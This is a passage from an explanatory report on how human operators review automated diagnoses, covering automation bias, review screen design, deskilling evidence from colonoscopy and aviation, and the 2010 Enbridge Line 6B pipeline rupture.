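With the earlier figures (a 4% error rate, $2,000 for a wrong diagnosis and $500 for an override), the reviewer with a *d′* of 2.3 should be slightly more suspicious, catching 65% of errors and overriding 2.7% of right diagnoses. But this would only raise the value of a review from $28.40 to about $28.90. If better evidence raised *d′* to 3, the same reviewer could catch 82% of errors and override 1.8% of right diagnoses, and a review would be worth about $47. In this example, a useful second sensor improves the review far more than telling the reviewer to be more careful.

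Reviewers should be more suspicious of the software's diagnoses when an override is cheap. In the earlier leak example, the software classified 884 pressure drops as harmless, but two of them were leaks. If a needless visit costs $300 and a missed leak costs $100,000, the reviewer with a *d′* of 2.3 should be suspicious enough to send a technician to about 10% of the drops that are actually harmless. At that level of suspicion, the reviewer would catch about 85% of the leaks the software missed.

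The figures from Chanda and colleagues show how a display can change doctors' willingness to accept an LLM's answer. The doctors judged whether each source supported the answer. The table covers cases in which only the doctor or only the LLM had been right.

| Doctor's view of the sources | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d′* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one seemed to support the answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 28 of 121 (23%) | 0.34 | 0.56 |
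| None seemed to support it | 23 of 25 (92%) | 33 of 50 (66%) | 0.99 | −0.91 |

Doctors who saw apparent support for an answer were much more willing to accept it, whether or not it was right. They also seemed worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but there were so few cases that this difference could easily be chance. The researchers did not assign the support at random, so doctors who already found an answer persuasive may have been more likely to see support for it.

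Inattention can look like willingness to accept the automated diagnosis. If the reviewer who catches 60% of wrong diagnoses approved half of all cases without taking in the readings, the catch rate would fall to 30% and overrides of correct diagnoses would fall to 1%. *b* would rise from 0.9 to 1.4, but *d′* would fall only from 2.3 to 1.8. Asking reviewers what the readings were, as the Berlin researchers did, helps distinguish an inattentive reviewer from a trusting one.

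### Judging before seeing the diagnosis

If a wrong diagnosis sways people, one remedy is to have them reach their own conclusion before they see the automated one. Of the 14 unaided students, 13 diagnosed the critical fault correctly, which shows how valuable independent judgment can be.

Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the automated diagnosis can still change their minds afterwards. The doctors in Chanda's study all committed to an answer first, but they still gave up a right one in 17 of the 48 cases where the LLM was wrong. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion in a randomized trial of diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both arrangements improved on conventional resources, but working with the AI was not automatically better than using the AI alone.

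Judging first also leaves a record of what the operator thought without the software, which may be the larger benefit. The utility can then see which wrong diagnoses the operator would have caught alone and how often seeing the software's diagnosis led the operator to change a right answer to a wrong one.

An independent judgment makes a review take longer. If it lengthens a review from six minutes to ten, for example, an operator can review 12 cases in two hours instead of 20. If all the cases are equally likely to be wrong and the quick review catches 60% of errors, the slow one would have to catch every error in its 12 cases to catch as many. A utility should therefore reserve independent judgments for diagnoses where a mistake could do serious harm, and use the quicker review for the rest.

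### Evidence, explanations and a second sensor

Showing the raw evidence helps most when it adds information the reviewer's usual display leaves out. In the talk *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) described experiments with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. An aid recommended maneuvers to keep aircraft apart, then unexpectedly gave advice that would have sent one into another's path. Everyone saw the aircraft from above, and half also had a side view showing altitude. Those with the side view handled the bad advice much better, and they did slightly better when the advice was good. On the gas main, the missing information might be the pressure on a neighboring main, which could show that the cold is not to blame.

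Showing the operator a rival diagnosis gives them something to test. Extra flow into a street fits both a leak and heavy demand, but an operator who sees only "heavy demand" may take the flow as confirmation. The list of diagnoses should also include "something else". Listing alternatives is a sensible precaution, but the user study of GridOptions did not test whether seeing several options helps people catch errors.

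The screen should prompt the operator to name a reading from an independent sensor that confirms the diagnosis, because opening another chart is not enough. Three of the Berlin students would have entered "normal" for a flow that was far too low, so the software should compare the entry with the recorded value, which would at least make the operator look again. The requirement also has to be easy to meet. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants completed about 98% of the necessary checks for simple faults but 91% for the hardest ones, and those with the most automated aid tended to leave out the test adjustments.

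Rejecting a diagnosis should not take more work than approving it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people who checked AI-generated labels were less likely to change them when they also had to supply the correction. If approving a diagnosis takes one click but rejecting it requires a form, reviewers will catch fewer wrong diagnoses.

Written explanations have a poor record. *AI Consilium* summarizes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained errors. An explanation that makes right and wrong diagnoses more persuasive by the same amount raises *b* without raising *d′*. The screen should therefore give the operator readings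 to check and show a written explanation only on request.

It is sometimes best not to show reviewers the software's diagnosis. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research suggesting that people can do worse with an aid than without one if the aid is right less than about 70–75% of the time. The threshold will differ between tasks, but a utility could start by hiding the diagnosis for any fault type on which the software's accuracy is below that range.

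### Accountability, second reviewers and caps

Instructions that stress accountability may not make reviewers more careful. Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, tested instructions meant to make people more or less engaged and accountable. When the diagnostic aid failed, both groups struggled, with few differences between them. The aid had stopped working rather than given a wrong answer, so the instructions might matter more in a real review.

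Social pressure can even make decisions worse. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which people worried about how others would see them, although nothing material depended on it. They followed the AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less often but were no better at judging it. The advice was right 85% of the time, while the answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time, so their accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

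An operator who expects blame for every wrong diagnosis may reject correct ones too. A utility that wants accountability should judge operators on the errors they catch, the correct diagnoses they override, and whether they checked the right evidence, because one bad outcome is a poor measure of a review's quality.

**A second reviewer.** The experiments above tested people working alone, so the benefit of a second reviewer is calculated here from assumed catch rates. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of errors, and either can reject a diagnosis, together they catch 84%. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases. If each catches 95% of the easier half of the errors and 25% of the harder half, the average is still 60%, but together they catch only about 72%.

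A second reviewer also adds wrongful overrides. If each reviewer independently overrides 2% of correct diagnoses, the pair overrides about 4%. With the earlier costs and a 4% error rate, a second review at $10 would roughly break even if the reviewers caught errors independently, and would lose about $10 in the more realistic case where they don't. A second review makes sense for an action such as cutting off a hospital, where a mistake costs far more. The second reviewer should have different evidence if possible, and should answer before seeing the first reviewer's answer.

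**A cap on cases.** The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that both novices and experts became complacent when other tasks competed for their attention, and that simple practice did not fix this. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has usually been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift.

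These findings support limiting the number of reviews and spreading them over the shift, but they don't establish what the limit should be. The utility could start with 20, as in the earlier example. It should then compare the catch rate on an operator's first few cases with the rate on the last few, and reduce the limit if the later rate is lower.

### A review screen for the gas main

Suppose the pressure in a gas main falls on a cold morning. The software attributes the drop to heavy demand and recommends doing nothing. If it is wrong, gas could be left escaping. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that people reportedly defer to a machine most when it labels a case normal. The review could run as follows.

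1. The screen shows the pressure chart, the outdoor temperature, the condition of each sensor, the crew schedule and any recent calls about a smell of gas. It does not show the diagnosis. If someone has reported a smell near the main, a technician leaves at once and the review continues in the meantime.
2. The operator has a minute to choose the most likely cause: a leak, heavy demand, a faulty regulator, a faulty sensor, street works or something else.
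3. The screen asks for a reading from another sensor that would help to separate heavy demand from a leak. The operator looks up the pressure on a neighboring main, which should also have fallen if the cold is responsible, and types it in. If the entry doesn't match the recorded value, the screen asks the operator to look again.
4. The software's diagnosis appears beside its strongest rival, in type of the same size, with the readings that fit each one and those that don't. If the neighboring main's pressure is normal, that reading appears as evidence against heavy demand. A written explanation is one click away.
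5. The operator chooses "no action" or "send a technician". Both choices take one click and a short reason. An operator who suspects a leak can always add a visit, but can't use this screen to cancel one that the software has ordered.
6. The system saves the operator's first answer, the reading, the final choice and the time taken. The crew's findings go into the same record if there is a visit.

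The utility can calculate *c*, *f*, *d′* and *b* from those records if it also sends crews to a random sample of the cases where nobody suspected a leak. It will probably also need made-up cases, known as seeded faults.

The full sequence is too slow to use in every case. The operator could skip it for a leak report that only sends a technician, and for a ruptured main the valve should close before anyone opens the screen. None of these experiments tested all the steps together. Before adopting the screen, the utility should compare it with the present one in a simulator replay like the one that follows the silent trial, and measure both time spent and errors.

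## What experience adds to a review and how to keep it

The review screen gives an operator a minute to name the most likely cause of a pressure drop before the software's diagnosis appears. A minute is too short to work through every possibility, but experienced operators can still name a likely cause because the situation reminds them of a similar one they have seen before.

### How experienced people diagnose

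The psychologist Gary Klein reached this view by studying the commanders of firefighting companies. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though Klein's team had expected them to compare two. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes the process. A commander recognizes a type of fire, thinks of a response that suits it and imagines carrying it out in that building. If the response seems likely to work, the commander gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it or moves on to the next most plausible response. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

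Kroposki's slides apply the model to grid operators. An alarm reminds the operator of a similar case. The operator runs a simulation to check the response, then issues instructions, such as changing the output of power plants. The slides then add AI, a digital twin and better displays to help with these steps. But if software finds the similar case, the operator gets less practice at finding similar cases.

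An operator who has worked through many cold mornings knows that gas pressure drops across the whole district when the boilers start and recovers later. A drop on one main at three in the morning doesn't fit that pattern. Noticing such a mismatch is probably more useful to a reviewer than naming the cause quickly, and Kahneman and Klein count it as a sign of real expertise.

Experts can't always explain what they noticed. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't describe how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and identified the cues they had been using. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

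### When to trust an operator's intuition

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, so he and Klein expected to disagree. Instead, they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They would trust an experienced fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse, but not a trader's feeling about a stock.

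Feeling sure cannot replace either condition, because people tend to be confident when their evidence is consistent, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. An operator might feel certain after seeing three charts that all use data from the same faulty sensor.

Common faults on a gas main can meet both conditions. Cold mornings and failing sensors happen often and leave similar traces, and a crew can usually find the cause within a day. But if the operator's shift ends first and nobody passes on what the crew found, the operator has handled another case without getting feedback.

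Rare disasters usually fail the second condition. The physics is regular, so there are cues to learn, but hardly anyone has had the chance to learn them. If a certain fault occurs once every ten years on a network where five operators share the shifts equally, each operator will be on duty for one every 50 years on average. Operators who rely on recognition will still reach an answer when the fault occurs, but they will take it from the closest familiar situation, as operators at the pipeline company Enbridge did in 2010 when they explained away the alarms from a ruptured oil pipeline.

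People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he infected the patients. A gas operator who cancels visits because the leak reports "look like cold weather" also gets misleading feedback. No crew goes out to find a leak, so every cancellation seems to have been right.

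Expertise varies by task, even within one job. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A utility should therefore decide how much weight to give an operator's judgment on each kind of fault, based on scores from the silent trial rather than years of service.

### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians with statistical formulas, gave the classic example of when to overrule a formula. In it, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight, but then someone mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Sticking with the formula would be silly, because the broken leg is decisive and the formula didn't account for it.

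The arithmetic shows how strong such a fact has to be:

odds of a leak afterwards = odds before × (chance of the new fact if there is a leak / chance of it if there is not)

Suppose the software detects a pressure drop, gives a 90% probability of a leak (odds of 9 to 1), and proposes closing the valve. A crew's log that the software doesn't have shows the operator that the crew began lowering the pressure in the minute the drop started. If that entry is 100 times as likely when there is no leak as when there is one, the odds fall to 0.09 and the probability to about 8%. The operator should leave the valve open and ask the crew to check for gas. If the operator instead had a vague feeling that was twice as likely when there is no leak, the probability would fall only to 82%.

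| What the operator may know | How it could change the diagnosis | Whether the software could have it too |
|---|---|---|
| A crew is working on the main | The drop may be deliberate | Yes, if crews log their work promptly |
| The sensor has given false readings before | The drop may not be real | Yes, from repair records |
| One valley is much colder than the weather station | Heavy demand is more likely than the software assumes | Partly, with more thermometers |
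| A technician hears hissing or smells gas | A leak is much more likely | Only after someone reports it |
| A colleague on the last shift saw the same pattern | The cause may already be known | Yes, if the handover notes are good |

Facts that recur, such as crew schedules, belong in the software. Operators will still have an advantage in knowing the unusual facts that nobody thought to record.

But people also see broken-leg exceptions where there are none. Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons in his book, and formulas predicted better than experts in almost all of them. Kahneman and Klein cite a later count by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The formula was better in 63, the experts were better in eight, and there was no real difference in the other 65.

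Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In a 1970 study, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to sort patients into two diagnoses using personality test scores, then built a formula to imitate each clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. They used only the clinicians' own knowledge, but applied it the same way every time.

These studies compared experts with formulas, and most didn't test what happens when an expert sees the formula's answer and may overrule it. They also come largely from fields where the cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein point out that none of them found clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula used, and that formulas need enough similar past cases and stable conditions. Both may be lacking for a gas main after major street works. The evidence is therefore a better argument against overruling software on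 a hunch than against having a reviewer at all.

Suppose operators review 1,000 diagnoses. In 20 cases, they know a fact the software lacks that shows its diagnosis is wrong. In another 60, they have only a hunch that it is wrong, and the software is right in 90% of those. If they override all 80 diagnoses, they correct 26 errors but reject 54 correct diagnoses. If they override only when they can name such a fact, they correct 20 errors and reject no correct diagnoses.

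Whether an override needs a stated reason should depend on what the override does. An operator who feels uneasy should be free to send a technician without giving a reason. Requiring a reason for every override would have silenced the nurses, who were right before they could explain why. But canceling a visit, or reopening a valve that the software has closed, should require a fact that someone else can check.

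### Whether experience makes a better reviewer

Some of the most direct comparisons of experienced and inexperienced users of an automated aid come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for growths called polyps. Software can mark possible polyps on the screen during the exam. The doctor then decides whether each one is a polyp, much as an operator decides whether to believe a leak alarm.

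Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used such an aid, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. With the aid, the less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of examinations, up from 31.9%. The experienced doctors' rate fell from 28.3% to 26.7%, which could easily be chance. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the experienced doctors may have had less to gain or been less willing to use the aid well.

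A much larger American trial found no such difference. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports on randomly chosen veterans' hospitals that received the same brand of device. According to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), 269 doctors at 42 sites had it. The odds of finding an adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, rose by 22%. The gain did not depend on how long ago the doctor had qualified, so an aid can apparently help experienced doctors too. Years since medical school are a crude measure of skill, but this trial is the better evidence because it included so many more doctors.

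Both results are about detecting more, but a reviewer also has to reject wrong diagnoses. Half the American doctors who answered a survey said the devices gave too many false positives, and a detection rate doesn't show who was best at dismissing them. Seniority doesn't protect people from automation bias either, as the pathologists who abandoned correct answers showed.

Experience may matter most for noticing what the software has left out. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) separates knowledge of how a system should work from experience of how it actually fails, which comes from debugging and investigating incidents. Siddique argues that engineers who start from an AI's list of hazards spend most of their effort, perhaps 60–70%, checking the list and look less for hazards that are missing. The percentage is estimated rather than measured, but the argument fits what the Berlin students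 did. They treated checking diagnoses and watching for missed faults as separate jobs.

### Why automation uses up the skill it depends on

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the best-known argument about skill loss in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a plant partly because they think operators are unreliable. They then leave operators the tasks they couldn't automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine work, but automation gives operators less practice.

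Bainbridge described several abilities that operators lose when they only watch a process. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. An operator who has only been watching may make it swing back and forth, and then can't tell whether a fault or clumsy control is causing the swings. Diagnosis also suffers, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they build it up only by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators who only watch also lose track of the plant's current state. Operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing.

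The decline in skill may take years to show, because the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand and still have those skills. Their successors can't be expected to have them. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators rarely have to step in.

Some studies support this argument, but it does not establish how fast skill fades. It is also weaker where alarms are frequent, as Bainbridge recognized, because operators get practice by dealing with them. An operator who works out the cause of several pressure drops a day will probably keep that skill, but may lose it if they approve the software's diagnoses instead.

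### What happened when doctors worked without the aid

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provided the first evidence that using AI might make doctors worse at a task that matters to patients. Four Polish clinics began using an AI detection aid in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether doctors used it, so the same doctors worked with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the aid was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

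Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The design leaves room for other explanations. Poland suspended its screening program on January 1, 2022, and the clinics filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The patients also differed between the periods, although the fall in detection remained after adjustment for age and sex. Detection rates fell furthest at the two clinics where they were highest at the start, which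 tends to happen after an unusually good spell.

Even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had AI. Either they had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something besides the AI had changed. It isn't possible to tell which from the study. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same.

Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting loss in their trial, which is the closest thing to a follow-up. After the aid was gone, the experienced doctors found polyps in 27.2% of examinations, compared with 28.3% at the start. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but almost all of that gain disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctors did the examinations, because some with low detection rates did only a few in the last phase. The odds ratio for the experienced doctors was 0.93,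 with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. This is consistent with a modest loss but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, though the two studies counted different kinds of polyp.

The difference may be due to timing, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect wears off once the aid is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have been paying less attention, which would also be more plausible than losing a skill of 28 years in three months. A control room is more like the Polish clinics, because the software is normally on and the operator has to cope when it fails.

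A longer Japanese study, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found that detection without the aid held up, but three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, pointed out that examinations without AI found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of those with it. Its authors suspect that the aid distracts doctors with trivial growths. The two groups of patients were matched, not randomly assigned, so this is unproven. Still, a gas company that tests its operators' skills should count the dangerous leaks they find separately from the small ones.

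Evidence from pilots suggests that thinking skills may fade before manual ones. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their manual flying was mostly intact, even when they seldom practiced it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments. Recognizing a failed instrument is close to what a gas operator does when deciding whether a sensor is faulty. The nuclear simulator studies are less useful for judging how skills fade, because they compared levels of automation and did not follow crews through months of using an aid.

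### Keeping the skill and what it costs

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift. For diagnosis, the software could keep working but hide its answers for an hour, and alert a supervisor if it has found a leak and the operator has sent nobody. Storm days should be exempt. In the invented silent trial, operators were right 81% of the time and the software 90%. If operators handled 50 of a year's 1,000 pressure drops unaided, the company could expect four or five more wrong diagnoses, and the alert should limit the harm they cause.

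Unaided time may not be enough, though. Nearly half the examinations in the second Polish period were done without AI, and detection still fell. The company should score the work done in the unaided hour and check for a decline.

Simulator drills are the only way to give most operators experience of rare faults. According to Bainbridge, a primitive simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a dynamic one to learn to recognize faults that show up as changes over time, and a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. For a company with 12 operators, half a day of drills per operator each quarter takes 24 working days a year, plus the cost of the instructor and the simulator.

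Some of the drills should include a confident wrong diagnosis, since the Berlin students who had encountered one were less likely to follow the next. The drills should also include plenty of correct diagnoses, or operators will learn to reject every diagnosis. Bainbridge warned that operators would trust a computer less if it were made to fail more often on purpose, which is a good reason to run these drills in a simulator.

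No drill can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. To prepare people for such faults, Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies and having them practice solving problems with the information they have. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Klein's premortem, a method for testing plans, could help here with little effort. The crew imagines that the proposed action has ended in disaster, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. This method suits a planned shutdown better than an emergency such as a ruptured main.

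Field work teaches operators things their screens don't show, such as what a failing regulator sounds like or which sensor floods every spring. Two weeks of field work a year for each of 12 operators takes about half of one person's working year, which the company has to cover with overtime or another hire. Operators without a field qualification would have to go as assistants. The case for rotation is an inference from the two conditions for expertise, so a company that can't afford it for everyone could start with operators who have never worked in the field and see whether their diagnoses improve.

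Feedback on overrides is cheaper, and it should reach the operator who made the decision. Crew visits already show whether many overrides were right. If 60 overrides a year would otherwise go unchecked and a visit costs $300, checking them all costs $18,000. But an operator who hears only about overrides learns nothing from the wrong diagnoses they accepted. The company should also pass on the findings from its random checks of accepted diagnoses, even if that means checking only half the overrides.

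Training junior staff is the hardest problem, because the software takes over the routine cases they used to learn from. If it handles 900 of 1,000 pressure drops, a new operator sees only the 100 most doubtful and has no ordinary cases to compare them with. An editorial on the American colonoscopy trial, which Calafiore quotes, warned that the aid being tested could become a crutch for trainees and hide their weakness until someone took it away.

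One solution is to have juniors diagnose old cases whose causes the crews confirmed, and to show them the software's answer and the true cause only afterwards. At ten minutes each, 20 cases would take a little over three hours a week and add up to about 1,000 cases a year. The mix of cases should match that of live work, where most of the drops are harmless. A junior would then review live cases beside a senior operator, and would work alone only after passing a test without the software.

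The senior operators have to contribute what they know to those lessons before they retire. The researchers who interviewed the neonatal nurses confirmed their findings with nurses at another hospital, then turned the cues into a training program for new nurses. A gas company could do the same by asking its veterans about particular leaks they suspected before the instruments showed anything, and checking the cues they mention against the records. The interviews would take the veterans away from the control room for some days, and a few of the cues would probably prove unfounded.

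## Settling a disagreement between system and operator when time is short

On July 25, 2010, a leak alarm sounded on Line 6B, an oil pipeline run by the Canadian company Enbridge. The operator had 29 years of experience, and the colleague mentoring him after a long absence had 30, but both accepted a wrong explanation for the alarm. The software had correctly detected a leak, but staff on three shifts overruled it for more than 17 hours.

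### The rupture of Line 6B

Line 6B carried about 11.9 million gallons of crude oil a day from Indiana to Ontario, and Enbridge ran it from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the pipe broke near Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 p.m. eastern time, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. The pumping station just upstream shut down automatically, and three alarms appeared almost at once. By 6:03, the leak-detection software, which compares the amounts of oil entering and leaving a section of pipe, had raised its alarm for the largest leaks.

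The analyst responsible for the software blamed the alarm on column separation, a gap that forms in the liquid where the pressure is low enough to turn some of the oil to vapor. Column separation and a rupture look similar on the screen because both leave less oil in the pipe than the software predicts. The alarm cleared within minutes, which reassured the operators. But these alarms clear after any shutdown because the oil stops flowing, and the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero all night.

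A new shift took over at about 8 p.m. The incoming operator knew about the planned restart but later said nobody had mentioned the alarms. Enbridge did not require a written handover.

By then people in Marshall could smell the oil. A resident called 911 at 9:25 p.m. to report a very strong odor of natural gas or perhaps crude oil. Firefighters searched with a gas detector that probably couldn't have picked up the oil unless it was very close, and they left at 10:54. When more people called, the dispatcher told them that the fire department had already investigated, and nobody told Enbridge about the odor.

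The operator restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., and the leak alarm returned at 4:12. Enbridge's rules required a shutdown if staff couldn't close a column separation, a gap in the oil, within ten minutes. But a shift lead and the night analyst told the operator to keep pumping. A colleague had pointed out a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill the gap before the ten minutes began, and the other shift lead estimated that filling it would take 20 minutes. They pumped for about an hour, during which the operator remarked that the line either had drained or was leaking. Oil was entering at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but only 71,062 gallons had reached the far end.

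The shift lead then phoned the on-call supervisor, who said they could either treat the alarms as a leak or try again. The analyst called the alarm false. The NTSB's *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) Group Chairman Factual* (2012) records that the shift lead suggested consulting regional management, but the procedure for false alarms did not require it. The operator at the receiving terminal suspected a leak and said so, but the analyst dismissed the idea. The second restart lasted from 7:20 to 7:52 a.m., and the pressure just past Marshall never rose above 4 pounds per square inch.

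On the third shift, a new operator looked back at the previous evening's data and noticed the sudden pressure drop. At 10:16 a shift lead asked the regional manager whether someone should walk the line. The manager didn't think it was necessary, because nobody had phoned to report a leak, and agreed to a third restart. At 11:17 a worker from another utility called to report oil in a creek. Enbridge began closing the nearest valves within a minute.

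### Why the misreading seemed reasonable

Few of the staff had dealt with a rupture, but column separation was routine. The night analyst told investigators that it accounted for three of every five calls in a typical shift. The staff also had good reason to distrust the software that night, because it was using the wrong pressures after Enbridge closed valves at another station, Niles, to let an inspection tool pass. The operator already expected a difficult start because the pumps at Niles were off.

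But the staff were applying the base rate for the whole network to a place where column separation was unlikely. It usually forms on high ground, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. Line 6B had produced only three such alarms in the previous year, none of them near the break. The volumes didn't fit column separation either. The shift lead thought about 600 cubic meters had drained away overnight, yet pumping in 1,600 had not filled the gap. He told the supervisor that the oil was either packed into the line somewhere or on the ground.

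The regional manager treated the lack of phone calls to the company as evidence that the pipe was intact, but residents had been calling 911 all night. An electrician had also walked around the Marshall pumping station and found no oil, but the break was 0.6 miles away.

Enbridge had made this mistake before, in 1991, when its Line 3 ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and spilled 1.7 million gallons. Control room operators blamed column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour. EPA's *Response to Comments Regarding Public Comments Received* (2017), a court filing from the US environmental regulator's case against Enbridge, describes the mistakes in the two accidents as nearly identical.

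Enbridge adopted the ten-minute rule in response to the 1991 accident. As first written, it required operators to stop the line if they couldn't find a reason for abnormal readings within ten minutes. Column separation counted as a reason, so operators could satisfy the rule with a wrong diagnosis. By 2010 a separate procedure also required a shutdown if the column separation lasted ten minutes, but one operator told the NTSB that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. Managers believed that any leak would be small because the rule existed.

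The operator had the authority to stop the line at any time, but the analyst ended up leading the team. The supervisor deferred to the analyst, who had gone beyond judging the software and proposed a cause and a remedy. The NTSB compares this to a 1990 accident in Detroit, where an airline captain who had just returned from a long absence followed the first officer's directions onto an active runway.

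### What each hour of delay cost

The spill totaled 843,444 gallons, 81% of which escaped during the two restarts. By mid-2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million. The table divides that cost evenly among the gallons spilled.

| | Hours | Gallons released | Gallons per hour | Cleanup cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps running | 1.5 | 683,436 | About 456,000 | About $410 million |
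| Pumps off | 15.8 | 160,008 | About 10,000 | About $9 million |

The costs are only a rough guide, because cleaning up half as much oil would not have cost half as much. The pipe probably also lost oil fastest just after it broke, so an hour's delay that evening would have cost more than one the next morning.

If the operator had stopped ten minutes after the first alarm of the first restart, and nobody had tried again, the pumps would have run for 18 minutes. At the average rate, that would have kept nearly 550,000 gallons out of the wetland and river. Refusing to restart until someone had inspected the line would have kept out all 683,436 gallons. The line was already shut down when the first leak alarm sounded, so the decision to restart mattered even more than the ten-minute limit.

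### Three ways to settle it

A utility can let a person overrule the software, which makes sense when the operator knows something the software doesn't. But it also has to decide whose judgment to follow when people disagree. At Enbridge, the operator and the terminal operator both suspected a leak, but the analyst's opinion was followed.

One option is to let the system prevail, so that every leak alarm stops the line. That would have cut both restarts short, but it would also have caused many needless shutdowns. In 2010 Enbridge's analysts received between 1.6 and 4.2 calls about leak alarms per 12-hour shift.

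The third way is a safe default, an action that follows automatically if nobody settles the question in time. The staff may investigate the alarm, but pumping stops unless they disprove it by the deadline. A well-informed operator can still prevent a needless shutdown.

The default is worth using even when a leak is very unlikely. Ten more minutes of pumping into the broken pipe released about 76,000 gallons, which cost $69 million to clean up at the average cost per gallon. If a needless shutdown cost $100,000, stopping would be worthwhile whenever the chance of such a rupture exceeded about one in 700.

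### What the consent decree required

The US government sued Enbridge over this spill and another that year. The case ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The court approved it on May 23, 2017, and EPA's *Seventh Modification of Consent Decree* (2023) shows that it was still being revised six years later. The version EPA (2016) filed at the start of the case assigned every leak alarm to three people: the operator, the leak-detection analyst and a senior technical adviser. Most of its alarm rules correspond to something that went wrong in 2010.

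| What happened in 2010 | What the 2016 version required |
|---|---|
| The alarm cleared by itself when the oil stopped flowing. | The alarm stays active until the operator shuts the line down to investigate, or all three people confirm that they have found the cause, accounted for the missing oil and ruled out a leak. |
| The analyst's view of the software settled the matter. | The analyst checks the software. The operator and the adviser investigate separately, whatever the analyst concludes. |
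| Staff used a draft procedure to pump for longer than ten minutes. | If the team can't rule out a leak within ten minutes, the operator stops and isolates the line without consulting anyone. |
| The supervisor approved a restart because the analyst called the alarm false. | Pumping resumes only after staff have found the cause or verified that the pipe is sound, and have recorded how. |
| The night shift did not hear about the alarms. | Each team member gives an electronic record to the person taking over. |

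The operator must stop the line immediately, rather than within ten minutes, if a new rupture alarm sounds or if a leak alarm coincides with two other unexplained signs, such as a sudden drop in pressure. An outside report of a leak, such as a call from a firefighter, also starts a ten-minute limit.

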